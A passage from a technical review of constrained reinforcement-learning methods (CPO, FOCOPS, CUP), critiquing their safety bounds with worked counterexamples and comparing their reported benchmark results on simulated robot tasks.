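$$\frac{2\gamma(1-\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}})}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big(\omega(|S|-1)+1\big)$$

on $\epsilon_C$ times the average of $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the first part is 19,800 for $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}=0$ and 990 for $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}=0.95$, which looks like a twentyfold gain. But the second part grows with the number of states.

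| Number of states | Propositions 1 and 2 | With the missing factor restored | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 16,600 | 19,800 |
| 10 | 9,370 | 157,000 | 19,800 |
| 22 | 20,500 | 345,000 | 19,800 |
| 1,000 | 931,000 | 15.6 million | 19,800 |

With equal error terms, the GAE bound is looser than CPO's when $|S|$ exceeds $1+1/(\gamma(1-\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}))\approx21.2$, which means 22 or more states. With the missing factor restored, it is looser for two or more states. The bound is infinite for a walking robot, which has infinitely many states because its positions and velocities are continuous.

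A dependence on $|S|$ is suspicious in any case. Recording a robot's position to one more decimal place multiplies the number of states by ten and the penalty by nearly ten, even though the robot behaves the same way.

The factor comes from Lemma 2, which limits the distance between $\bar d^\pi$ and $\bar d^{\pi_k}$. Its proof first mistakenly takes the absolute value of the total change in next-state probabilities, which is always zero because both sets of probabilities sum to one. Later the proof adds up the differences between the policies over every state, including any the robot never visits. Turning this sum into an average over visited states brings in $|S|$, but that step is not valid in general, since the policies may differ mostly in states the robot rarely reaches.

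The mixture formula gives a better result in one line. The starting distribution is the same for both policies, so it cancels:

$$\big\|\bar d^{\pi}-\bar d^{\pi_k}\big\|_1=\frac{1-\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}}{1-\omega}\,\big\|d^{\pi}-d^{\pi_k}\big\|_1\le\frac{1-\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}}{1-\omega}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[2D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_k,\pi)[s]\big].$$

CPO's bound rests on the same inequality. At the usual settings, the coefficient is 83.2. Lemma 2 multiplies this coefficient by $\omega(|S|-1)+1$ and averages over $\bar d$ instead of $d$. The bound's dependence on the number of states is therefore an artefact of the proof. Removing it would make the bound finite for continuous states but would not fix Theorem 1's treatment of later steps.

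### The preprint's tighter bounds

In their preprint, Yang and colleagues claimed that their bounds were tighter than CPO's by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma=0.99$, and that this partly explained CUP's good results.

The claimed hundredfold improvement concerns the case $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}=0$, where GAE plays no part. The preprint first bounds the error from changed state visits with a formula that contains $1/(1-\tilde\gamma)$, which in this case equals $1/(1-\gamma)$, as in CPO's bound. This factor is missing from the next proposition, and its absence accounts for the improvement.

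An example shows that it cannot be left out. Suppose a robot's old policy always stays in a safe corridor and would also act safely if it entered a side room. The new policy enters the side room with probability 1% at each step, never leaves, and incurs a cost of 1 at every step inside. At $\gamma=0.99$, its cost return is 49.7. The surrogate predicts no increase, because entering the room is harmless if the robot then follows the old policy. The preprint's penalty therefore bounds the increase at 1.98, while CPO's bounds it at 198.

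For larger $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}$, the preprint's penalty has the numbers of states and actions in the denominator, so it approaches zero as the problem grows. With 100 states and 5 actions, at the usual settings, the coefficient is about 0.0105 in the preprint and about 93,000 in the NeurIPS paper, nearly nine million times as large. CUP's scores didn't change between the two versions, so the two bounds can't both explain them.

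### A bound that includes errors in the value network

A simple argument partly answers the question that the bounds address. Suppose the cost value network is wrong by at most $e$ in any state. In the average GAE estimate, the error in the first state is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the comparison between actions. The errors in later states mostly cancel between neighbouring steps. The remaining error is at most $\gamma(1-\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}})(1+\omega+\omega^2+\cdots)\,e$, which equals $\tilde\gamma e$. The effective discount $\tilde\gamma$ is therefore the largest share of the value network's error that GAE can pass on to the comparison between actions.

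We can add this to CPO's error term. Writing $\hat A_C$ for the average GAE estimate, and taking $\epsilon_C$ in CPO's sense, we get

$$\Big|J_C(\pi)-J_C(\pi_k)-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi_k}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}-1\Big)\hat A_C\Big]\Big|\le\Big(\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{2\tilde\gamma\,e}{1-\gamma}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}[D_{\mathrm{TV}}].$$

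The surrogate here keeps CPO's weight of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the ordinary state distribution. The number of states does not appear.

For a policy change with an average KL divergence of 0.02, the average of $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is at most 0.1. A value error of 1 can then shift the predicted cost return by up to 19.8 at $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}=0$, by up to 16.6 at 0.95 and by nothing at 1. The usual setting of 0.95 therefore removes only about a sixth of the worst-case bias. The worst case requires errors with the same sign over many consecutive steps, and GAE does better when the errors fluctuate. The bound also leaves out sampling noise, which is the reason not to choose $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}=1$.

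### A guarantee that improves as the penalties vanish

Theorem 2 is CUP's safety guarantee. Let $\chi$ be the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k+1/2})$, the distance covered by the first stage, and let $\iota=\tilde\gamma(\omega(|S|-1)+1)/((1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\omega))$. According to the theorem, one full update satisfies

$$J(\pi_{k+1})-J(\pi_k)\ge-\frac{\iota\,\alpha\sqrt{2\chi}}{1-\tilde\gamma}\,\epsilon_V,\qquad J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le b+\frac{\iota\,\beta\sqrt{2\chi}}{1-\tilde\gamma}\,\epsilon_C.$$

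In Remark 2, Yang and colleagues let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ shrink to zero over training, and conclude that the return never falls and that the policy becomes safe in the limit.

This is backwards, because a smaller distance penalty $\alpha$ and a smaller safety margin $\beta$ allow larger steps with less margin, which should weaken a guarantee. For the three-stride robot, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.03 reduces the factor $\alpha\sqrt{2\chi}$ in the bound from 0.53 to 0.08, even though $\chi$ increases from 1.58 to 3.34.

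The units in the inequality also don't match. In the first stage, CUP subtracts $\alpha\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ from a reward, so $\alpha$ has the units of reward. So does $\epsilon_V$. Their product is a reward squared, while the left side of the inequality is a reward. Suppose we measure rewards in units 1,000 times as large, which divides every reward by 1,000, and divide $\alpha$ by 1,000 too. CUP then chooses the same policies. The fall in return is divided by 1,000, but the permitted fall is divided by 1,000,000. If the theorem held in all units, repeating this would show that CUP can never lower the return. The same argument with costs would show that it can never exceed the limit.

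The three-stride robot contradicts this. Its discount factor is 0, so $\iota=0$ and under Theorem 2 the reward cannot fall. When it starts exactly at its cost limit, with $\alpha=0.3$, $\beta=0$, unrestricted policies and exact advantages, the first stage changes the probabilities of the long, medium and short strides to (0.961, 0.026, 0.013). The projection then changes them to (0.433, 0.034, 0.533), which meets the cost limit but lowers the reward by 0.15. The reward falls further as the penalty shrinks, by 0.166 at $\alpha=0.03$.

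The theorem also uses the wrong distance. $\chi$ measures how far the intermediate policy is from $\pi_k$, but the robot runs $\pi_{k+1}$, which can be further from $\pi_k$ after the projection. With $\alpha$ above 1.73, the first stage leaves the three-stride robot's policy unchanged, so $\chi=0$. If the robot was 0.05 over its limit, the projection still has to change the policy, and the reward falls by 0.081.

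A sound version of the cost guarantee has the opposite dependence on $\beta$. Use CPO's surrogate in the second stage, and let $\beta^*=\sqrt2\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$, the margin that covers CPO's error term. Any policy that satisfies the constraint then has

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le b+(\beta^*-\beta)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k+1})[s]\big]}.$$

A larger margin reduces the possible violation, and setting $\beta=\beta^*$ rules violations out. But $\beta^*$ is very large, the same problem Achiam and colleagues had with their strict penalty. At $\gamma=0.99$, it is about 14,000 times $\epsilon_C$. Even if $\epsilon_C$ is only 0.01, a step with a divergence of 0.02 needs a margin of 19.8, nearly the whole cost limit of 20 in the Humanoid task.

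CUP's program avoids that drawback by setting $\beta$ to zero, and Theorem 2 would then guarantee that no update exceeds the limit. No such guarantee is possible, even with CPO's more accurate surrogate, as in the example of the robot near the staircase. If the robot's limit allows an increase of 0.0198, the new policy satisfies the surrogate constraint exactly, but its true cost return exceeds the limit by 0.0099.

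## How far can the trained policy stray from the ideal one?

FOCOPS can fit its network as closely as possible to the ideal policy $\pi^*$ and still produce a policy that exceeds the cost limit. In 2020, a NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper pointed out that $\pi^*$ satisfies the surrogate cost constraint but the closest network policy is not guaranteed to, and asked whether FOCOPS might therefore be less safe than CPO or PCPO in some environments. The reviewer also asked how the fitted policy relates to the solution of CPO's original problem, which is restricted to network policies.

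The concern is justified. The abstract of Zhang and colleagues' paper claims an approximate upper bound on the worst violation throughout training, but the bound in the paper is on $J_C(\pi^*)$. The robot runs the network's policy instead of $\pi^*$. The paper describes that policy as an approximation to $\pi^*$ and gives no bound for it. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer considered the concerns resolved and recommended acceptance.

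### A bound for the network

We can derive the missing bound from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two distributions can differ when their KL divergence is small. In any state, the average cost advantages of $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi^*$ differ by at most

$$\max_a|A_C|\,\sum_a\big|\pi_\theta(a|s)-\pi^*(a|s)\big|\;\le\;\max_a|A_C|\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)[s]}.$$

Averaging over states replaces the divergence with FOCOPS's loss, $\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)[s]]$. We then add CPO's error term for the network policy, whose own average divergence from $\pi_k$ we call $D$:

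$$J_C(\pi_\theta)\;\le\;b+\frac{\max|A_C|}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2\mathcal L(\theta)}+\frac{\sqrt{2D}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The middle term comes from the imperfect fit. With $\mathcal L(\theta)=0.01$, $\max|A_C|=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it is about 14, more than half of a typical cost limit of 25. Keeping it below 1 would require a loss under 0.00005.

The last term can be even larger. If $D$ is also 0.01, $\epsilon_C$ can reach 0.14 in a state with that divergence, which makes the term about 200. In the worst case, the states visited by the old policy are therefore a bigger source of error than the fit.

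The middle term partly reflects extra cost that a policy can actually incur. For the three-stride robot at its limit, the highest-cost policy with a divergence of 0.01 from $\pi^*$ has an average cost advantage of about 0.10, against a bound of 0.14. But a policy can also be that far from $\pi^*$ at no extra cost, as with the robot's current policy, which is 0.012 away and exactly at the limit.

### A perfect fit that breaks the limit

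The following example answers the reviewer's question. Zhang and colleagues use a Gaussian policy that chooses the torque of each motor independently. Suppose a robot has two motors with torques $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the current policy draws each from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The robot is at its cost limit. Its advantages are

$$A=a_1,\qquad A_C=a_1+a_1a_2,$$

so pushing harder with the first motor earns reward but adds cost, and there is a further cost when both motors push in the same direction.

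With $\lambda=5$, the correct multiplier for $\pi^*$ is $\nu\approx0.50$. The ideal policy raises the average of $a_1$ to about 0.10 and offsets the cost by making the two torques negatively correlated, so that the motors tend to push in opposite directions. Its average cost advantage is zero, and its divergence from $\pi_k$ is about 0.01.

An independent Gaussian can copy the harder push but not the correlation. Minimising FOCOPS's loss exactly gives a policy with means of about 0.10 and −0.01 and standard deviations of 1. Its average cost advantage is 0.10. If every state is like this one, the surrogate cost return is 10 over the limit at $\gamma=0.99$, although the loss is only 0.005. (Pinsker's inequality gives no limit here, because $A_C$ has no maximum.)

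CPO applies the constraint to the network policy itself. This network can't push harder within the trust region without exceeding the limit, so CPO would leave the average push unchanged. The FOCOPS policy therefore differs from the solution of CPO's problem even with perfect data and unlimited training.

The network also stays at the limit only if $\nu=1$, about twice the correct value for the ideal policy $\pi^*$. Solving FOCOPS's dual exactly would therefore give the wrong $\nu$ for this network. FOCOPS instead uses a shortcut that adjusts $\nu$ according to the cost of the policies the robot actually runs, so it can correct for a poor fit, though with a delay.

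### Why training doesn't reveal the gap

In FOCOPS, measuring the gap between the trained policy and the ideal one requires the constant $\log Z(s)$, which the training loss leaves out. Estimating this constant requires the advantages of several actions in the same state, but a run of the robot records only one action per state.

Estimating $\log Z$ from the single recorded action would give a badly biased answer. The logarithm of one exponential weight is $(A-\nu A_C)/\lambda$, which averages to zero under $\pi_k$. For the three-stride robot with $\lambda=1.5$ and $\nu=0$, the estimate would average 0, but the true value is 0.309.

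Averaging the exponential weights over the whole batch and taking the logarithm gives an upper bound on the average of $\log Z(s)$. Adding the computed loss gives an upper bound on the gap. However, noise in the advantage estimates inflates this bound. Suppose every action is equally good, so the true gap is zero at the start of an iteration, and the normalised advantages are pure Gaussian noise. At $\lambda=1.5$ and $\nu=0$, the bound would still be about 0.22.

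Checking the network's surrogate cost, as CSPO does, is much easier and more relevant to safety. With 2,048 independent samples and a policy change of 0.02 in KL divergence, the estimate's standard error, in units of the cost return at $\gamma=0.99$, is about 0.44 times the standard deviation of the cost advantages. In practice the samples are correlated, and reusing the training data makes the estimate optimistic. A fresh batch would avoid this optimistic bias, but the robot would have to run the new policy to collect it.

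### Different causes, different effects on cost

A poor fit can have several causes, and its size doesn't reliably predict its effect on cost. In the table below, the first row is for the robot with two motors, and the others are for the three-stride robot with $\lambda=1.5$, starting at its limit. The target is the policy that FOCOPS trains towards, which differs from the correct $\pi^*$ when $\nu$ or the advantages are wrong.

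| Cause | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\text{target})$ | Average cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian can't coordinate two motors | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Training stops halfway, with the correct $\nu$ | 0.003 | 0 |
| $\nu=0$, early stopping at $\delta=0.02$ | 0.166 | 0.15 |
| $\nu=0$, training finishes | 0 | 0.54 |
| Errors in the cost advantages, training finishes | 0 | 0.02 |

Taking too few gradient steps often still leaves the policy within the cost limit. The surrogate cost is linear in the action probabilities, so a policy halfway between $\pi_k$ and $\pi^*$ has a surrogate cost halfway between theirs. If both are within the limit, the halfway policy is too. A network doesn't follow the straight line between the two policies exactly, but for small updates the difference is usually slight. The main drawback is lower reward, since the robot gets only half of the available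 improvement.

This probably happens often near the end of training, when the learning rate falls towards zero but the normalised advantages keep the target as far away as before. The network may then move only a small part of the way to each target.

Early stopping can make the robot safer if the target is unsafe, as it is when $\nu=0$. The policy at which training stops has a divergence of only 0.028 from the correct $\pi^*$ but still exceeds the limit by 0.15, so even a policy close to the correct one can substantially violate the constraint.

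Errors in the advantages change the target policy but not how closely the network fits it. In the last row, the cost estimates are 0.3 too low for the long stride and 0.3 too high for the medium one. With $\nu$ chosen to meet the limit under these estimates, the robot takes too many long strides, and its true cost exceeds the limit by 0.02. The loss would be zero, so even measuring the gap between the network and its target exactly would not reveal this error.

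More training therefore helps only when the target is right and the network can get close to it. A wider policy class, such as a Gaussian with correlated torques, would solve the two-motor problem but would not correct a bad cost estimate or a wrong $\nu$.

### CUP's unfinished projection

CUP avoids one of these problems because its second stage searches for a network policy that satisfies the surrogate constraint. An exact projection is therefore within the limit even if the network is very restricted. For the robot with two motors, the first stage would push harder with the first motor, and the projection would undo that increase because the network can't offset its cost.

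An inexact projection is riskier in CUP than in FOCOPS. An unfinished CUP projection leaves the policy closer to the intermediate one, which is allowed to exceed the limit, while an unfinished FOCOPS update leaves it closer to the current policy. In the earlier example with clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$, CUP's first stage takes the three-stride robot 0.12 over its limit. If the second stage covers only half the distance to the correct projection, the robot is still 0.06 over.

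Yang and colleagues' printed update formula takes only one gradient step on the projection loss, starting from the old weights $\theta_k$, so it would mostly keep the old policy. For the three-stride robot with a table of softmax weights and $\nu=0$, a step of size $\eta$ covers about $\eta/3$ of the distance to the intermediate policy, or 3% at $\eta=0.1$. The robot would gain little reward and add little cost.

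The paper's pseudocode instead minimises the projection loss fully, repeating this in a loop. It does not test whether the resulting policy meets the surrogate constraint, and it has no early stop. Theorem 2 assumes that both stages reach their exact solutions, so even if its proof were sound, the theorem would not cover either procedure when training falls short of those solutions.

CUP can compute the distance between its intermediate and final policies because both are networks, whereas FOCOPS cannot compute the distance to $\pi^*$. But CUP's distance is hard to interpret, since a small value could mean either that the intermediate policy was already nearly safe or that the projection made little progress. As with FOCOPS, the surrogate cost of the final policy would be a better check, and it would also show the effect of a wrong $\nu$.

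### What the experiments say about the gap

Zhang and colleagues don't report $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$ for any task, so their experiments provide only indirect evidence. On all eight of their tasks, FOCOPS's average cost at the end of training was at most about 3% above the limit, so the worst case in the Pinsker bound evidently did not persist. But these costs are averaged over ten random seeds and each seed's last 100 episodes, which can hide violations after individual updates.

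For small updates, the divergence between $\pi_k$ and the target is proportional to $1/\lambda^2$, so raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 3 should cut this divergence to about a ninth. In the FOCOPS tests, however, the average cost was the same at both values, and the reward was almost the same. If a poor fit to the target were the main cause of violations, we would expect a larger change in cost. The result is consistent with the view that repeated corrections to $\nu$, rather than an accurate fit, keep FOCOPS near its cost limit.

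The most direct ablations are Vuong and colleagues' tests of SPU, described earlier, which had no cost limit. The KL term stops the network from moving past $\pi^*$, and removing it eliminated most of SPU's lead over TRPO. Removing early stopping made little difference, although it often ends training before the network reaches $\pi^*$. The loss seems useful for choosing the direction and limiting the size of each update, but reaching its minimum brings no clear benefit.

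These tests don't answer the reviewer's question about safety, because a poorly fitted network could lose little reward and still exceed the cost limit. Another reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper asked for experiments on how the practical simplifications affect the guarantees. For FOCOPS, this would mean varying the number of gradient steps and the policy class while recording the surrogate cost after each update. One could also reset a simulator to a recorded state and try many actions there to estimate $\log Z$ and measure the gap itself.

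### Policies without a fitting stage

Another option is to use the ideal policy itself, without fitting another policy to it. Song and Zhao (2023), in *Towards Optimal Pricing of Demand Response*, do this for an electricity company that sets hourly prices to shift its customers' use away from peak hours. They maximise the expected advantage within a KL trust region, which gives Theorem 1's formula with $\nu=0$. They find $\lambda$ by solving the dual numerically and use the resulting $\pi^*$ as the next policy. "Constrained" in the paper's full title refers only to the trust region, as the problem has no cost limit.

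With three customers and 25 possible prices for each, there are 15,625 combinations of prices, so a computer can evaluate $Z(s)$ as an ordinary sum. Continuous prices are harder. After $K$ updates, the policy is

$$\pi_K(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{A_k(s,a)}{\lambda_k}\Big),$$

where $A_k$ is the advantage at update $k$. To choose a price, the program needs the advantages of prices it has never tried, for every past update. Song and Zhao's algorithm doesn't specify how to store or sample such a policy. A network could learn the sum in the exponent, but then the approximation error would move from the policy to the advantages.

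Song and Zhao report that their method learned faster and reached a higher reward than TRPO, PPO and several other algorithms, with three customers and with 30. They attribute this to the unrestricted policy, but they ran each method only three times, and there is little reason to think the task needs such a policy. In their model, the price in one hour doesn't change demand in the next. If the company weights its profit at least as heavily as its customers' costs, the reward has a single peak in each customer's price. A narrow Gaussian centred on that peak would be nearly optimal, so their method may have done better because of how it updates the policy rather than which policies it can represent. To tell which explanation is right, they would have to run the same update with and without fitting a network to the result.

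## How well do FOCOPS and CUP perform in experiments?

In the papers that introduced them, FOCOPS and CUP each earned more reward than the algorithms they were compared with on most tasks, while staying at or near the cost limit. The two papers' results are hard to combine because they report very different scores for the same algorithms on the same tasks. A 2026 comparison by researchers who developed neither method is less favourable. In most of its results discussed below, FOCOPS and CUP earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian, a simpler algorithm, and exceeded the cost limit.

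### FOCOPS on walking and circling robots

Zhang and colleagues compared FOCOPS with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on eight tasks, with ten random seeds for each algorithm. They wrote their own version of CPO and adapted public code for the two Lagrangian methods.

Six of the tasks have a speed limit, set at half the cost that an unconstrained agent incurs. At $\gamma=0.99$, a robot moving at a steady speed $v$ has a cost return of about $100v$. HalfCheetah's limit of 152 therefore allows about 1.5 metres per second, and Humanoid's limit of 20 allows only 0.2.

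In the other two tasks, a robot earns reward for running around a circle of radius 10 and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow strip through the middle. The discount factor is 0.995, so a cost limit of 50 lets the robot spend about a quarter of its discounted time outside the strip. Training on these tasks took 10 million time steps.

Each cell below gives the reward, followed by the cost in brackets.

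| Task | Limit | FOCOPS | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.1 | 1,830 (102.8) | 1,406 (100.3) | 1,586 (107.8) | 1,291 (98.8) |
| HalfCheetah | 152.0 | 1,612 (152.4) | 1,471 (150.1) | 1,622 (164.9) | 1,141 (151.5) |
| Hopper | 82.8 | 1,953 (81.8) | 1,167 (80.4) | 750 (87.6) | 1,434 (81.3) |
| Humanoid | 20.1 | 4,530 (18.6) | 3,953 (15.8) | 4,062 (19.2) | 471 (18.9) |
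| Swimmer | 24.5 | 31.9 (25.3) | 20.3 (23.9) | 21.2 (28.6) | 29.7 (24.7) |
| Walker2d | 81.9 | 2,486 (81.3) | 1,040 (78.1) | 1,153 (80.8) | 2,074 (81.7) |
| Ant-Circle | 50 | 966 (49.9) | 391 (50.0) | 417 (50.4) | 637 (50.4) |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50 | 1,106 (49.9) | 671 (47.9) | 698 (49.6) | 1,025 (50.3) |

FOCOPS earned the most reward on every task except HalfCheetah, where TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.6% more but exceeded the limit by 8.5%. On six of the eight tasks (all but HalfCheetah and Swimmer), the 95% confidence interval for FOCOPS's reward lies entirely above those of the other algorithms.

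FOCOPS's average cost was 0.2% over the limit on HalfCheetah and 3% over on Swimmer. Both confidence intervals include the limit, so these results don't show a real violation.

CPO stayed further below the cost limit, by 21% on Humanoid, so part of FOCOPS's lead over CPO may come from using more of the allowed cost. But this can't be the main reason, because on Ant-Circle both algorithms were at the limit and FOCOPS earned about 2.5 times as much reward.

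### PPO-Lagrangian's score on Humanoid

The largest gap in the table is between FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid. The simulator's default reward gives this robot 5 points for every step it stays upright, and a run lasts at most 1,000 steps. At such a low speed limit, walking adds little, so the task is mostly to stay upright. FOCOPS's score of 4,530 means the robot stayed up for roughly 900 steps, while PPO-Lagrangian's 471 means it fell after fewer than 100.

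Zhang and colleagues conclude that PPO-Lagrangian's performance "deteriorates drastically" on harder tasks, but results in their appendix suggest a much smaller gap between it and FOCOPS. In the normalised results for the ceiling $\nu_{\max}$, PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.73 on Humanoid at every finite ceiling and FOCOPS scored 0.87. If 0.87 corresponds to a reward of 4,530, then 0.73 corresponds to about 3,800, which is eight times PPO-Lagrangian's score in the main results.

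These figures should agree, because the listed setting for PPO-Lagrangian is $\nu_{\max}=1$, one of the values in the appendix. The figures also differ on Ant (about 1,760 versus 1,291) and Hopper (about 1,900 versus 1,434). A few unlucky seeds can't explain the Humanoid score of 471, since its confidence interval is only 49 points either side. The paper doesn't mention the discrepancy.

In the appendix, FOCOPS still outperforms PPO-Lagrangian on the speed-limit tasks, but by only about 10% on average. This is a fairer estimate of its advantage than the Humanoid result.

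### Other cost limits and new random seeds

A constrained algorithm should work at whatever cost limit its user chooses. Zhang and colleagues also trained FOCOPS with limits at 25% and 75% of the unconstrained agent's cost, again with ten seeds. They report that its policies satisfied the constraint at each limit. They did not run the other algorithms at these limits, so the test supports the claim that FOCOPS controls cost but not that it earns more reward than the others.

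They then tested trained agents on random seeds that had played no part in training. For each algorithm, they picked the agent with the highest reward among those within the limit at the end of training, and ran it for ten episodes. FOCOPS earned the most on every speed-limit task except Hopper. But it exceeded the limit on three of the six:

| Task | Limit | FOCOPS's reward | FOCOPS's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
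| Ant | 103.1 | 1,935 | 105.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 152.0 | 2,184 | 158.4 |
| Hopper | 82.8 | 2,446 | 81.3 |
| Humanoid | 20.1 | 4,867 | 21.6 |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 39.4 | 17.2 |
| Walker2d | 81.9 | 3,149 | 73.4 |

On Humanoid, the whole confidence interval is above the limit. We would expect this from the way the agents were chosen, because an agent can be within the limit over its last 100 training episodes partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to new episodes. Anyone who picks an agent this way should leave some margin below the limit.

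Zhang and colleagues' generalisation test is weak because a new seed changes the starting position and the random choice of actions, but not the robot, the ground or the speed limit.

### CUP on MuJoCo

Yang and colleagues tested CUP on five of the same tasks, in the same MuJoCo simulator, with ten seeds. They added FOCOPS and PCPO to the baselines and ran all the algorithms themselves. They used the official code for FOCOPS and a public OpenAI library for CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian.

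| Task | Limit | CUP | FOCOPS | CPO | PCPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103 | 1,744 (99.1) | 1,663 (101.3) | 1,030 (120.8) | 91 (174.8) | 481 (131.1) | 1,012 (112.5) |
| Hopper | 83 | 2,026 (80.0) | 1,688 (102.3) | 876 (76.6) | 215 (36.6) | 1,025 (40.4) | 1,010 (83.3) |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 33.4 (23.3) | 28.2 (26.5) | 18.8 (42.1) | 37.7 (74.4) | 27.4 (49.6) | 35.6 (54.9) |
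| Humanoid | 20 | 1,067 (19.9) | 543 (20.0) | 327 (26.1) | 962 (48.7) | 308 (18.2) | 322 (22.9) |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50 | 769 (48.2) | 713 (47.7) | 238 (43.6) | 525 (50.8) | 384 (53.8) | 243 (41.2) |

On all five tasks, CUP was within the cost limit and earned more reward than any other algorithm within the limit. PCPO and PPO-Lagrangian earned more on Swimmer, but their costs were three times and twice the limit, respectively. CUP's lead over FOCOPS is small on Ant (5%) and on Humanoid-Circle (8%), where the reported ranges overlap.

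In a separate test, Yang and colleagues trained CUP on Swimmer with limits from 10 to 30 and report that it learned safe policies stably throughout that range. They also found that varying $\epsilon$, the width of the clipping band, had little effect.

The list of settings adds to the doubt about which version of CUP produced these results. It gives CUP a temperature of 1.5 and a trust region of 0.02, though neither setting appears in CUP's published pseudocode. It lists the clipping coefficient, which does appear there, as "N/A". Every entry in CUP's column matches the FOCOPS column. This could be a copying error, or CUP's code may have shared more with FOCOPS than the paper describes.

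### The same algorithms with different scores

The next table shows how the baselines' rewards changed between the two papers. Each middle column gives an algorithm's reward in Yang and colleagues' paper as a percentage of its reward in Zhang and colleagues' paper. The last column compares CUP's score with the original FOCOPS score.

| Task | FOCOPS | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | CUP vs original FOCOPS |
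|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 91% | 73% | 30% | 78% | 95% |
| Hopper | 86% | 75% | 137% | 70% | 104% |
| Swimmer | 88% | 92% | 129% | 120% | 105% |
| Humanoid | 12% | 8% | 8% | 68% | 24% |
| Humanoid-Circle | 64% | 35% | 55% | 24% | 69% |

FOCOPS and CPO both scored lower on every task in the CUP paper than in the FOCOPS paper. CUP beats the original FOCOPS scores only on Hopper, by 4%, and Swimmer, by 5%, and the ranges overlap on both. The results therefore show that CUP beat FOCOPS as Yang and colleagues ran it, but they don't establish that it beats FOCOPS at its best.

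The two papers' results differ most on Humanoid. At nearly the same cost limit, FOCOPS's score dropped from 4,529.7 in the FOCOPS paper to 542.5 in the CUP paper, and CPO's dropped from 3,952.7 to 326.95. CUP's winning score of 1,066.8 is far below both scores from the FOCOPS paper. The robot earns 5 points for each step it stays upright, so CUP's score means it fell after about 200 steps. None of the algorithms in the CUP paper learned to keep the humanoid standing, so this result compares robots that all fell early.

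Less training is an unlikely explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained on the speed-limit tasks for about a million time steps. Yang and colleagues averaged their results over the last 500 iterations, or 2.5 million steps. If the runs lasted only 500 iterations, that average would include the start of training, which would lower it. But an agent that reached 4,530 after a million steps and stayed there would still average more than 2,700 over 2.5 million steps.

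The listed settings for FOCOPS are also almost the same in both papers, except that the batch size rose from 2,048 to 5,000 steps and the regularisation of the value networks fell from 0.003 to 0.001. A larger batch means $\nu$ changes less often for a given amount of data, but this alone seems unlikely to make the robot fall over. The settings differ more for the circle task, where Zhang and colleagues used much larger batches and a higher discount factor.

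The two papers used different implementations of CPO, which can explain some of the change in its scores. But the FOCOPS code came from the same source both times, so the code doesn't explain the change in FOCOPS's scores. A shared cause is more likely, since nearly every algorithm did badly on Humanoid in the later paper, regardless of where its code came from. That cause might be a different version of the simulator or a difference in how the program rescales the robot's observations before they reach the network, but the tables of settings don't cover either.

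The Hopper results are puzzling in a different way. FOCOPS had a cost of 81.8 in its own paper, just under the limit, but 102.3 in the CUP paper, 23% over it. At that level of violation, $\nu$ would rise by about 0.19 per iteration and reach its ceiling of 2 within 11 iterations. The ceiling shouldn't have been a problem, because even a ceiling of 1 kept the cost on Hopper close to the limit in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

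The FOCOPS run on Hopper may have used the wrong limit. Its cost of 102.3 is close to 103, the limit for Ant. But a looser limit should also have allowed more reward, and FOCOPS's reward was lower than in the original paper. Checking this would require the experiment's configuration files.

### CUP on navigation tasks

Yang and colleagues also used four tasks from Safety Gym. The robot is either a point that turns and moves forward or a car with two independently driven wheels. In the Goal tasks it must reach a series of target positions, and in the Button tasks it must press a series of highlighted buttons. The cost limit is 25 for all four tasks.

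| Task | CUP | FOCOPS | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.7 (24.7) | 12.5 (34.7) | 21.3 (39.0) | 19.2 (28.2) | 16.2 (21.8) |
| PointButton | 19.5 (26.7) | 8.4 (18.6) | 17.7 (69.6) | 5.4 (25.2) | 4.7 (30.4) |
| CarGoal | 27.4 (30.8) | 17.7 (25.5) | 33.0 (30.5) | 17.8 (23.0) | 19.9 (29.6) |
| CarButton | 12.1 (29.4) | 9.5 (19.6) | 5.8 (93.9) | 0.5 (23.2) | 0.4 (16.2) |

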